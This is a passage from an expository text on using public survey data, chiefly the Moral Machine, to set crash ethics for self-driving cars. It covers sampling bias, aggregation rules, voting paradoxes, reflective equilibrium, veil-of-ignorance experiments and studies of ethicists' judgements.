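Awad and colleagues tried to correct for this in the United States by reweighting their respondents to match census data on sex, age, income and education. Reweighting gives more influence to people from groups that are underrepresented in the sample. If women make up 27 per cent of respondents but half of the population, for example, each woman's answers count about 1.85 times and each man's about 0.68 times. After reweighting, the direction and order of the nine preferences stayed the same, except for the weak preference for pedestrians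 over passengers.

They also split their worldwide respondents in two by each of six characteristics, including age, sex, income and religious belief. In every split, both halves leaned the same way on all nine preferences. Reweighting by any one of these characteristics could therefore strengthen or weaken a preference but not reverse it. This is good evidence that the surplus of young men did not create the preference for saving the young.

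But reweighting cannot correct for characteristics that nobody recorded. A 70-year-old woman who seeks out a website about deadly car crashes may not think like other women her age, and giving her answers more weight does not make her more typical. Critics quoted in The Outline's *What would the average human do?* describe the site's visitors as people with internet access and an interest in "killer AI".

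The worldwide averages also give more influence to countries with more visitors and to people who played more often. The 130 countries in the comparison had between 101 and 448,125 respondents each. Visitors made an average of about 17 decisions, and someone who completed five sessions contributed five times as many decisions as someone who completed one.

Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what society prefers. They say that recruiting representative samples in hundreds of countries would have been extremely difficult, and testing all nine preferences in each close to impossible. They add that their visitors arguably resemble the people most likely to buy self-driving cars early. That resemblance is useful to a manufacturer that wants to predict sales, but less reassuring for pedestrians, who will share the road with these cars without having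 chosen to buy one.

### Averages that fit nobody

Even a perfect sample can produce an average that describes no one in it. Suppose half of the public gives age a weight of 2 on the logistic scale and the other half gives it 0, for an average of 1. When a car must hit either a child or an adult, people in the first half spare the child 88 per cent of the time, and people in the second half 50 per cent.

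| Whose weight | Weight on age | Child spared |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the public | 2 | 88% |
| Second half of the public | 0 | 50% |
| One model fitted to everyone's choices | 0.8 | 69% |
| Mean of the individual weights | 1 | 73% |

A researcher who pools all the choices gets a weight of about 0.8, because 69 per cent of the choices favour the child. A researcher who estimates each person's weight and then takes the mean gets 1. Neither result matches anyone's view. If the second half of the public had a weight of −2 instead of 0, both methods would give 0, the same result as if everyone were indifferent to age.

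An average that fits nobody may still be a reasonable compromise. Suppose half the public cares only about the number of people saved and the other half only about saving children. A rule that treats one child as equal to two adults matches neither group's view. Both groups might accept it as fair, or both might reject it, and the average does not show which. A manufacturer that wants to avoid a public backlash needs to ask people whether they would accept the compromise.

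### A vote among models

Noothigattu and colleagues built the most developed system for turning the Moral Machine's answers into decisions. The website was originally meant to show how people judge these crashes, but the researchers realised its data could also be used to automate decisions. Their system works in four steps.

**Collecting answers.** The researchers used about 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million visitors, whom they call voters. Each voter had made about 14 choices.

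**Learning a model of each voter.** The system describes each outcome of a crash by 23 numbers, such as how many girls, doctors or dogs are in a group and whether its members are crossing legally. It then estimates how much weight the voter gives to each number. If x and z are the descriptions of two outcomes and β is the voter's list of weights, the probability that the voter prefers x is

P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

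The dot means multiplying each difference by its weight and adding the results. The function Φ turns that sum into a probability, much as the logistic curve does.

Running 1.3 million models would take too long for a car in an emergency, so the researchers average the models' weights in advance into a single list of 23.

**Voting on the case.** When a new dilemma arises, the car uses the averaged weights to score each available outcome and chooses the one with the highest score.

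A theorem in the paper connects the last step to voting. If voters' rankings all come from one list of weights plus random variation, the outcome with the highest score wins, or ties for first place, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike, and never makes an outcome lose because someone ranked it higher. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions, including plurality, in which the outcome with the most first places wins. A designer who accepts the averaged model therefore does not have to choose between these rules.

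The theorem covers this imaginary electorate, in which all disagreement is random variation around one shared view, but not a public divided into camps, like the one in which half the people care about age and half do not. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a mixture of several models might represent voters more accurately, but acknowledge that their theory would not apply to it. The theorem also does not show that the averaged weights represent the voters well or that the winning outcome is morally right.

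The researchers tested the averaging step on 3,000 dilemmas. They compared the system's choice with the winner of a vote among the individual models, counted by the Borda method, which awards points for each place in a ranking. The two agreed 98.2 per cent of the time with two possible outcomes and 95.1 per cent with ten. Averaging therefore loses little of the information in the individual models. The test does not show whether those models match the people they represent, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million voters would have decided these cases.

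The match is doubtful because 14 answers cannot determine 23 weights. In the researchers' simulations with 20 features and 30 answers per voter, the learned models picked the same winner as the voters' true weights only 74.6 per cent of the time. With 100 answers, the figure rose to 88.2 per cent. The researchers cite later work that improves predictions by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution. This lets everyone's answers contribute to each model, but where a voter's own answers leave gaps, the model relies partly on other people's views.

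### Who gets more say

Averaging weights can also let a minority override a majority. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer that the car stay in its lane, with a score of 0.5, so their models choose staying 69 per cent of the time. Another 40 people prefer swerving, with a score of 2, so their models choose swerving 98 per cent of the time. A vote would favour staying by 60 to 40, but the average score favours swerving by 0.5, so the car swerves.

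As with the simulator's coefficients, the 40 people's high scores may only mean that they answer consistently, not that they care more. This system therefore favours the most predictable people, whether or not they have the most at stake.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, remove this imbalance by giving every person's list of weights the same overall size. They then consider a majority and a minority, each with uniform views, and calculate how often the minority prevails when the two groups disagree. This proportion is always smaller than the minority's share of the population, and it falls as the groups' views diverge. By their formula, a minority of 30 per cent that agrees with the majority on half of all cases wins about 26 per cent of the disputed ones. If the groups agree on only a sixth of cases, the minority wins about 13 per cent of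 the disputed ones.

People who know how the system works could also exaggerate their answers. A voter who wants the car to give age a little weight might always choose to spare the younger person, to pull the average that way. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can always cancel out the minority's exaggeration with its own. If neither side can gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every disputed case. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate, but they might have one if a government announced that their answers would control real cars.

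### When majorities go in circles

The simulator's pairing model produced a circular ranking of three animals, which could easily have been chance with so few trials. But majority preferences can be circular even when every voter is consistent and makes no mistakes. Suppose a car can stay in its lane, swerve left or swerve right, and three voters rank the options as follows.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
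|---|---|---|---|
| Xenia | Stay | Left | Right |
| Yusuf | Left | Right | Stay |
| Zoe | Right | Stay | Left |

Xenia and Zoe prefer staying to swerving left. Xenia and Yusuf prefer swerving left to swerving right, and Yusuf and Zoe prefer swerving right to staying. Each option loses to another by two votes to one. If the software compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so the programmer who chose the order of comparison has decided who gets hit.

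The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Each Moral Machine dilemma offered only two outcomes, so none could reveal such a circle on its own. The system built by Noothigattu and colleagues avoids circles by giving every outcome a single score, but that score comes from one shared set of weights that replaces the voters' separate rankings.

Another option is to weigh preferences by how strongly people hold them. If Zoe cares a great deal and the others hardly mind, swerving right may be the best choice. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that somebody must then measure the strength of each view and compare it between people. He adds that some people hold values they refuse to trade for anything. If one person believes a car must never hit a bystander and another believes it must never sacrifice its passenger, treating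 both views as infinitely strong does not determine which should prevail.

### When a majority is likely to be right

Condorcet also gave the best-known argument for trusting majorities. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each voter has the same chance of choosing correctly and that voters' errors are independent. As the number of voters grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 if each voter's chance is above one half, and 0 if it is below.

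With 105 voters, each right 60 per cent of the time, the chance that at least 53 are right is

P(majority right) = Σ C(105, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(105 − k), for k from 53 to 105

which is about 98 per cent. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time.

The theorem makes precise the idea that averages are evidence of what is right. It also assumes that there is a right answer, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call its main metaphysical assumption.

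Suppose that people's errors are not independent. On 80 per cent of moral questions each person has a 65 per cent chance of being right, but on the remaining 20 per cent a shared prejudice lowers this to 40 per cent. Each person is still right 60 per cent of the time, but the majority of 105 people is right only about 80 per cent of the time, instead of the 98 per cent expected if errors were independent. A million people would do no better, because the majority would nearly always be wrong on the questions that the prejudice affects.

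The difference is even greater when we try to learn from a particular vote. Suppose the two answers seem equally likely beforehand, and 63 of the 105 people choose the first. If each person is right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the odds that the first answer is correct are about 5,000 to 1. With the shared prejudice, the odds are only a little over 2 to 1, because a 63 to 42 split is exactly what we would expect when the prejudice favours the wrong answer.

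Considering the two kinds of question separately does not make the theorem apply. Errors are then independent within each kind, but people are right less than half the time on the questions that the prejudice affects. Considering all the questions together restores the 60 per cent average but makes the errors dependent again. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that this tension between independence and competence affects most jury theorems.

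People who share no prejudice can still make the same error if they rely on the same evidence. Dietrich and List note in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors usually see one body of evidence, so if it is misleading, it misleads all of them. The two million visitors to the Moral Machine saw the same sort of simple picture, with no information about the car's speed or the chance that a victim would survive. The large number of respondents cannot make up for that missing information.

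Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that some voters may have been poorly informed or answered too quickly, but they believe that much of this noise cancels out when the system combines the models. That is plausible for careless clicks, but much less so for the preference for executives over homeless people, which is stronger in more unequal countries and so probably has a common source. For the same reason, the Moral Machine's range of countries is more valuable as evidence than its number of visitors. A single prejudice is less likely to explain agreement between societies whose prejudices differ, although people who visit the same website may still have much in common.

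Baum also argues that anyone who claims a crowd gives better moral answers than an individual needs a standard of "better". Using the crowd's own view as the standard makes the argument circular, and using another moral view means the designer has already chosen that view without asking the crowd. The 60 per cent in the example has the same problem, since nobody can measure how often people are right about morality without first knowing the right answers. Crowds could still give better answers than individuals, and answers to moral questions that are no longer in serious dispute might offer some support for this.

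### Three decisions before the first answer

Baum, a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, considers why designers might want a machine to follow society's views. They may think that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, or they may want to avoid making moral decisions themselves. Baum argues that designers cannot avoid these decisions because society has no single view to find, so they must decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them.

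Baum calls the question of whose views count "standing". A self-driving car could learn how fast to drive by watching its owner. That gives the owner a say, but not the people who breathe the exhaust or live with the effects on the climate. One study he cites found that a self-driving car's programming can change its energy efficiency per mile by 13 per cent, a large effect across a worldwide fleet. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and designers who follow the usual voting-age rules would leave them out. Surveys also leave out future generations and pets, which Moral Machine visitors often chose to sacrifice.

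When different ways of measuring people's moral views give different results, choosing between them is a moral decision. Baum's example is an environmentalist who drives fast. A car designed to copy her driving will speed, while a car designed around her answers about how people should drive will save energy. Either method could be defended as revealing her real view, so a designer who picks one is partly deciding how much the environment matters.

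The designer also has to choose what to ask about. The Moral Machine left out race and ethnicity, and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* points out that this omission is itself an ethical choice. The website did include social status. Ariel Procaccia, who helped design a system built on the website's data, told The Outline that if the car must kill either a homeless person or someone who is not homeless, it will kill the homeless person. He also said that the system was a proof of concept and was not ready for use. To prevent this result, a designer would have to remove status from the data and would need a moral reason for removing status but keeping age.

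In discussing how to combine views, Baum cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who wrote to it on Twitter. A small group of persistent users taught it to produce obscenities. Counting each person once might have prevented this, but that rule is not neutral either. The US Senate, for example, gives every state two seats regardless of population, to protect the small states. Similarly, averaging the Moral Machine's results by country rather than by person gives each respondent in a country with few respondents far more influence.

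A machine cannot make these decisions by consulting the public, because it would first need to know which public to consult and how. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which in many countries depended on a vote among men. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* summarises a later paper in which he considers how people might exploit the three decisions. For example, a manufacturer that wanted its cars to protect passengers could survey only car owners.

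Baum's argument shows that designers cannot avoid moral decisions altogether, but it is a weaker objection to giving people a say. Elections also depend on earlier decisions about who may vote and how to count the votes, yet few people conclude that a minister might as well decide alone. Baum accepts that consulting society can at least reduce how far designers impose their own views. But he is right that designers must separately defend their decisions about whose answers to count and how to combine them, because the survey's result cannot justify those decisions.

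### Better samples and fuller reports

An obvious remedy for selection bias is a representative sample. A national regulator could use one more easily than Awad and colleagues could, because it needs to cover only one country and could ask about fewer features. Bigman and Gray's first study used samples of this kind. A well-designed survey can still be wrong. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a designed survey of about 2,700 people in India overestimated vaccination by 14 per cent on average, while a web survey of about 25,000 people had an average error of 37 per cent. Even a perfect sample represents only the population that somebody chose, so better sampling doesn't settle whose answers should count.

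Another remedy is to publish the whole distribution of answers instead of an average. A regulator could then see whether a weight of 0.8 on age reflects a mild preference that everyone shares or an evenly split public. If everyone shares the preference, a rule that slightly favours children might satisfy nearly everyone. If the public is split, the regulator might be wiser to look for a rule that both sides can tolerate, which would require asking people what they could accept as well as what they prefer.

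The distribution alone is not enough to decide what a car should do, because the car can take only one action. The most literal way to follow a distribution is to pick one person at random and apply that person's preferences, which economists call random dictatorship. Feffer and colleagues note that this method gives every group influence in proportion to its size and gives nobody a reason to lie. They also report the objection that it leaves too much to chance. For example, a girl could die because the software happened to draw the answers of someone who doesn't think age matters, and that explanation would give her family little comfort.

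A more practical use of the full data is to try several defensible samples and aggregation rules and see which results change. The preference for saving more people is strong in every group that Awad and colleagues examined, so the designer's choice of method has little effect on its direction. The preference for pedestrians over passengers is weak, changed when the responses were reweighted, and depends on whether people imagine themselves inside or outside the car. A regulator who cites public opinion on that question should be able to explain her choice of respondents, viewpoint and aggregation rule.

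## What people would endorse on reflection

Even with a perfect sample and a fair aggregation rule, a regulator would be relying on answers that people might take back after more thought. Someone who chose to save an executive and let a homeless man die may be uncomfortable when she sees that choice written out as a rule for every car. Many philosophers would give her second thoughts more weight, because first reactions vary with mood, the wording of the question and self-interest, and hardly anyone thinks these are reasons to let one person die instead of another. If she sets such influences aside and still holds her verdict, she can at least defend it to the people the car might hit.

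### Ability, opportunity and desire

The political philosopher John Rawls published the best-known account of considered judgements in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that Rawls requires the person judging to have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. She must know the relevant facts, not be frightened or upset, and want the right answer even if another would benefit her. Rawls also excludes judgements made hesitantly. A quick judgement can still qualify, since most people see immediately that it is wrong to run someone over for fun, and that verdict meets every condition.

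| Condition | Driving simulator | Moral Machine website |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: knows the facts | Saw who was in the road, but not how badly a crash would hurt them | Knew who would die in the imaginary crash, but nothing about real risks |
| Opportunity: calm, with time to think | No with 1 second, doubtful with 4 | Yes, though nothing stopped a hasty click |
| Desire: wants the right answer, with no personal stake | Mostly, except when the driver's own life was at risk | No stake, but little reason to make an effort |
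| Confidence | No record | No record |

The simulator gives people the least opportunity to reflect, which was Keeling's complaint. The Moral Machine does better than its critics suggest, since its visitors had unlimited time and nothing to gain. But because they had nothing to gain, they may also not have cared much about getting the answer right.

The confidence condition makes these data less useful. People in the kidney studies wavered most over close calls, so a researcher who discarded every hesitant answer would keep mainly the easy cases, where designers need the least help. The philosopher Joseph Raz objects to the condition for another reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a man of far-right convictions who feels a faint pull towards equality. The condition would exclude that pull but keep his convictions. The philosopher David Lewis would include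 every opinion at the start and use later reflection to decide which to keep.

Later reflection is necessary in any case, because a calm, informed and disinterested person can still be confident and badly wrong.

### The executive and the homeless man

In reflective equilibrium, a person whose judgement about a case conflicts with a principle revises whichever she finds less convincing. Suppose Marta spares an executive in one dilemma and a doctor in another, and a homeless man dies each time. She then reads "A car should ignore social status" and firmly agrees. The slider data suggest that many Moral Machine visitors held this combination of views. If Marta chose the executive only because the page made her choose somebody, she has nothing to revise. If she thought the executive's status justified the choice, she has to revise either that judgement or the principle.

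Marta could give up the principle and accept that status counts. That would mean a car should spare a judge over a cleaner, and that a man who loses his job on Friday should have less protection when he crosses the road on Saturday. She is far more certain that this is wrong than she was about the executive.

Marta therefore looks for another principle that might explain her choices. Perhaps she was trying to save the person on whom more lives depend. That fits her choice of the doctor, but it gives no reason to save the executive, and if the homeless man looks after a sick sister, it is a reason to save him instead. She accepts this and reverses her choice about the executive.

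The new principle also has drawbacks. A car could apply it only if somebody collected information about everyone's job and family, and it would make parents safer than people without children. Marta decides that a car should not use it in a crash, although she thinks other traffic should make way for a doctor on an emergency call. She has changed both of her original choices and formed a new view about emergency traffic.

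Philosophers call the result narrow reflective equilibrium if a person only removes inconsistencies from her first judgements, and wide reflective equilibrium if she also considers rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant facts about the world. Marta's worry about collecting information belongs to the wide kind. So would the suspicion that her choice of the executive came from prejudice, but she needs independent evidence for it. If her only evidence is that the choice conflicts with her principle, the suspicion gives the principle no extra support. The philosopher Norman Daniels makes such independent support a general requirement, which Marta could meet by pointing out that Moral Machine visitors from more unequal countries favoured executives more strongly.

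Her brother might start from the same two choices and decide to keep the principle about lives that depend on others. Under this method, it may be that neither of them has made a mistake.

### What a better-informed self would say

Marta did this thinking herself, in an afternoon, but some theories appeal to what a person would conclude under ideal conditions, whether or not anyone ever reaches them. Wide reflective equilibrium in its purest form is such an ideal, because it requires considering every plausible principle and every argument for it, and Rawls doubted that anyone could do this. Knight's *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* describes even the initial considered judgements as made "under idealized circumstances and without errors", a standard that no survey respondent is likely to meet.

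Ideal-observer theories, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites David Hume and Adam Smith, appeal to one informed and impartial judge for everybody. In ideal-adviser theories, each person's judge is a version of herself who knows everything relevant and reasons without mistakes, and the standard is what this version would want the actual person to do. For example, a perfectly calm version of a nervous driver might be happy to take the wheel in an emergency, but she would advise her nervous self to buy a car that never hands over control.

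An ideal observer would give a car's designer one verdict, but ideal advisers could give as many verdicts as there are people, so the designer would again need a rule for combining them.

A critic can ask who decides which conditions are ideal. Even a requirement of calm may exclude compassion as well as panic. If the conditions also exclude emotional reactions left over from evolution, as Singer would wish, they remove much of the resistance to pushing a stranger off a footbridge, and the utilitarian verdict then depends a good deal on which conditions were chosen. Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that people can examine the conditions too, and can keep those reactions unless Singer persuades them to discount them. Singer thinks that a method this accommodating is close to vacuous. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon largely agrees with the description but denies that it is damaging,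 because under the method, nobody can declare a class of judgements justified or worthless before the reflection starts. A designer can avoid part of the dispute by making only the corrections that all sides accept, such as telling people how badly a car is likely to injure a pedestrian at a given speed.

People may also still disagree after reflection. Scanlon advises tracing two people's reasoning back to the point where they diverged and asking whether either made a poor decision there. If neither did, he accepts that both views may be equally justified. That is a reasonable position in philosophy, but a car can follow only one rule. Reflection may still have narrowed the disagreement. Marta and her brother now agree that an executive's rank is irrelevant, and they differ only about people on whom other lives depend.

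The last difficulty is that nobody can consult an ideal observer, and people who predict what one would say are likely to describe their own opinions. Researchers can partly address this by improving the conditions for reflection in steps and seeing which answers stay the same. As researchers spelled out more fully what equal treatment would involve, most people still wanted a self-driving car to ignore people's sex, but fewer wanted it to ignore their age. More thought probably wouldn't change the answer about sex, but nobody can say where the answers about age would settle.

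### Choosing without knowing who you are

Rawls also supplied the idea behind many of the experiments that try to make people reflect. In his thought experiment, people choose principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing what position they will occupy in it, so they can't favour themselves.

*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments, with more than 6,000 participants, on a short exercise based on the veil of ignorance. For the footbridge case, participants imagined an equal chance of being any of the six people at risk, so they would have a 5 in 6 chance of living if somebody pushed the stranger and a 1 in 6 chance otherwise. They said what they would want for themselves and then judged the ordinary case. People who had done the exercise were more likely to approve of pushing than people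 who had not. The exercise also led to more utilitarian choices about a medical dilemma, a real donation to charity and a policy for self-driving cars.

In one experiment, a car could kill its passenger to save nine pedestrians. Behind the veil, participants had a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian. A comparison group did the same kind of arithmetic with the odds reversed, so they would probably be the passenger, and later gave fewer utilitarian answers than the veil group. Huang and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from impartial thinking, not from practice with probabilities or with other people's viewpoints.

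Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021) object in *Moral Decision Making* that anyone with a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian has a selfish reason to save the pedestrians. But those odds follow from giving participants an equal chance of being each of the ten people, which is what impartiality means here. In a further experiment by the same group, described in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023), participants had even odds of being the passenger or one of the pedestrians, and they too became more likely to favour saving the greater number.

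It is unclear whether the veil-of-ignorance exercise corrects people's judgements or replaces them. In the footbridge case, the respondent is neither on the bridge nor on the track, so she has no self-interest for the veil to remove. She may oppose pushing the man because it uses him as a means. The exercise asks her to treat the case as a gamble over who she will be, which nearly always favours saving the larger group. Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings support consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. An opponent of consequentialism can accept every finding and still deny that morality is a gamble of this kind. The exercise more plausibly corrects judgements about cars, because most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, and earlier surveys found that they favour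 whichever they are at the time.

### Helping the worst-off

In other experiments, the veil made people less likely to favour the largest total. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, recruited 2,508 people for five online studies. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for money, on plots that ranged from sparse to dense. The participant chose a principle for an AI assistant, which would either collect as many trees as possible by working on the dense plots or help the worst-off players. Only some participants knew their own plot when they chose.

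In the second study, which had 890 participants, those who did not know which plot was theirs had 2.6 times the odds of choosing to help the worst-off compared with those who did. Three of the other studies found the same effect. It did not appear reliably in the fifth study, which replaced the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only the resulting harvests.

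This does not contradict the experiments on the footbridge and the car. In those dilemmas somebody dies whatever happens, so a rule that protects the worst-off person gives little reason to prefer either option. With the harvests, that rule and a rule that favours the largest total lead to different choices. What people choose behind a veil therefore depends on the options a researcher gives them.

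Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people stood by their choices. After the harvest, each participant learned of a new plot and said which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. For some, the principle that had benefited them the first time would now cost them money. Among those in this position who had chosen to help the worst-off in the second study, 66 per cent of the veil group kept to it, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their plot. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest, the figures were 29 and 33 per cent, so the veil did not make people more likely to keep whatever principle they had chosen.

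Some of the difference between 66 and 30 per cent may come from who made the choice in the first place, rather than from impartial choices surviving reflection. Suppose that 40 people in 100 always help the worst-off and 60 always choose whatever benefits them. On the sparse plots, all 100 choose to help the worst-off if they know their plot, and 40 per cent stand by it when they move to a dense one. Behind the veil, the 60 have to guess which choice benefits them. If half of them guess each way, 70 people choose to help the worst-off and 40 of them, or 57 per cent, stand by it on a dense plot. The rate rises by 17 points because fewer self-interested people made the choice, even if no one reflected on it.

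The participants' explanations suggest that more than this was going on. Those behind the veil mentioned fairness more often, and those who mentioned it were more likely to keep their choice. However, the veil had no clear effect on whether people kept their choice in the fourth study, where they knew the other players were computer programs, or in the fifth. Those two studies had about 250 participants each, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

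### Lifting the veil

Bruno and colleagues applied the same idea to a crash. They told 239 Italians that a car with one passenger was about to hit three pedestrians and could make one of three manoeuvres. The first gave the passenger a 1 per cent chance of survival and each pedestrian 99 per cent, for a total of 2.98 expected survivors. The second gave the passenger and one pedestrian 99 per cent each and the other two pedestrians 1 per cent each, for a total of 2.00. The third spread the risk, with chances of 42, 38, 38 and 90 per cent, for a total of 2.08. A person who chooses the third manoeuvre to improve the worst chance gives up nearly one expected survivor compared with the first.

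Everyone answered three times. They first saw only the percentages, then learned which belonged to the passenger and which to the pedestrians, and finally learned which person they were.

| What participants knew | Save the most | Spread the risk | Protect the passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages only | 63.6% | 32.6% | 3.8% |
| Everyone's role except their own | 51.9% | 41.8% | 6.3% |
| They were the passenger | 27.5% | 44.2% | 28.3% |
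| They were a pedestrian | 72.3% | 22.7% | 5.0% |

Adding the words "passenger" and "pedestrian" lowered support for saving the most people by about 12 points, even though the chances of survival stayed the same and nobody yet knew their own role. The two versions always came in the same order, so some people may only have been reconsidering their previous answer. Still, a designer who wants to know what people prefer behind a veil of ignorance has to decide how much the veil should hide, and theorists disagree about that. Rawls's veil hides more than that of the economist John Harsanyi, who gave people an equal chance of being anyone and expected them to maximise average welfare.

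Participants had reasoned twice from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their role. When they learned it, they immediately went back to favouring their own interests. Voters and buyers would also know their role. If an impartial answer lasts only as long as the exercise, it may still be the better moral judgement, but a manufacturer cannot use it to predict what its customers will accept.

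### Arguments, outcomes and company

Most reflection adds information, unlike a veil of ignorance, which removes it. Arguments can change people's moral judgements if they have time to consider them. Experience can also have an effect. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (2025) found that people came to rely more or less on moral rules depending on how decisions turned out.

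Learning from outcomes improves a person's judgement only if the outcomes are typical. Suppose a rule for cars gives the better result in nine crashes out of ten. A person who hears only about the tenth will be misled about the rule. The operator of a fleet could prevent this by showing her all ten.

People who reflect together hear objections they would not have thought of alone. For their study of social disadvantage, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit presented their theory to disadvantaged people and those who provide services for them, and revised it in response, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But groups also put pressure on people to agree, as Chen and colleagues found with forum verdicts. An experiment on group discussion therefore needs a comparison group that learns how many people hold each view but doesn't hear their reasons. Otherwise researchers can't tell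 whether the discussion improved people's judgements or only made them more alike.

### Asking ethicists instead

Since reflection is slow and hard to arrange, a designer might consult philosophers, who reflect professionally. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that this helps only if philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less open to irrelevant influences.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. The order shifted the verdicts of all three groups by similar amounts. It also affected the principles that philosophers endorsed afterwards. Depending on which cases they had seen first, 62 or 46 per cent of them accepted that using a death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. This is an example of a possibility Rawls had allowed, that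 the course of a person's reflection might affect the principles she ends up with.

For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), the same researchers tried to give expertise the best chance of reducing bias. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. They typically spent 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 seconds for the other half.

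Participants rated the switch version of the trolley case and a footbridge version with either a push or a trapdoor. The share who rated the switch and the push as equally bad was 24 per cent when the switch came first and 45 per cent when the push came first. Philosophers were no less sensitive to the order than the other academics, and neither expertise in these cases nor a settled opinion about them made a detectable difference. Among professors specialising in ethics, a group of only 99, the share who rated the two cases equally rose from 26 to 56 per cent when the switch came last.

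The instruction to reflect lowered the share of people who rated the two cases equally from 54 to 39 per cent, but it did not make their answers depend any less on the order. A minute of solitary thought can therefore change people's judgments without correcting a bias in them.

Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a programme certain to save 200 of 800 people and one with a 1 in 4 chance of saving all 800. Among philosophers, 32 per cent took the gamble when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and 79 per cent did when the same options were described by how many would die. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that readers may take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the difference reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have influenced answers to the second question as much as answers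 to the first, but it influenced them less.

Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later research has confirmed the order effects. The effect on principles is less certain, because the 2015 study did not replicate it for the principle about means and side effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known papers on the trolley problem, would have judged the cases differently if she had seen them in another order. A quick answer to a questionnaire is a poor measure of what a philosopher concludes after years of work and criticism. The experiments therefore weaken the case for polling ethicists, but they are no reason for designers to ignore ethicists' arguments.

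The public may even be the better source on some questions. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, argues that philosophers' verdicts on cases are biased by the principles they already hold. A committed utilitarian's approval of pushing the stranger, for example, is little independent evidence for utilitarianism. Baderin would take verdicts from the public and leave the theorising to philosophers, and Savulescu and colleagues build a policy procedure on a similar division of labour. The drawback is that nobody then does what Marta did, because the people who hold the judgements don't revise the principles.

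### Agreement at the yellow light

*Goodness behind a wheel* suggests that ethicists with different moral theories agree about everyday driving, which would make their judgements more useful to a designer. It surveyed 457 ethicists from a mailing list of scholars who had submitted work to a bioethics journal. A questionnaire sorted nearly all of them into three groups of similar size, according to whether they cared most about character, rules or consequences. They then judged drivers who were kind or cruel, obeyed or broke a traffic rule, and arrived safely or had a minor collision. The researchers found no sign that the groups responded differently to any of these features, and they take this as support for basing the decisions of self-driving cars on shared ethical judgements.

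The study compared group averages and did not measure agreement directly. If half of each group gave a driver 9 out of 10 and the other half gave him 1, the groups would have identical averages even though each was sharply divided. Many ethicists in different groups may also have held much the same mixture of views, because an ethicist counted as a consequentialist even if her score for consequences was only slightly above her next-highest score.

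The groups' shared judgement also changed with the format, since only the readers preferred drivers who broke the rules. An earlier study that used the same texts with a similar sample had not found this preference. A designer who wanted to program in the shared judgement about yellow lights would first have to choose between the responses to the video and the responses to the text.

The driver's character had the most consistent influence. Kind drivers scored 1.06 points higher than cruel ones in the text and 3.72 points higher in the videos, which opened with scenes such as a parent abusing a child. This finding is the hardest to transfer to a machine, because a self-driving car has no family life from which people could judge its character. The researchers suggest that gentle braking or courtesy at junctions could take the place of good character, but they tested only human drivers.

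In a second experiment, 146 students each judged 15 scenes in a room with a 360-degree screen. Asked for their personal view, they rated kind drivers 3.27 points above cruel ones, drivers who obeyed the rules 0.88 points above those who broke them, and drivers who avoided a collision 0.73 points above those who had one. They wanted drivers to keep the rules, as the ethicists who watched videos did, but they also gave some weight to the outcome, which those ethicists did not. Their moral outlook again made no clear overall difference. The experiment had no text version, so it cannot show whether the students would have reversed their view of the rules as the ethicists did.

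Even if ethicists agree, they may share a mistake. Most participants came from Western, educated and rich societies, and all the ethicists saw the same few stories. Agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it from different starting points, because a flaw in one theory is then less likely to explain it. Agreement is also useful in practice, whether or not it is correct. If people who care most about rules and people who care most about consequences both want a car to stop at a yellow light, an engineer can write that rule without deciding which theory is better. The researchers leave open whether the agreement would hold when lives are at stake, and moral theorists have disagreed about the original trolley case for decades.

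## Whether public opinion has authority even where it may be mistaken

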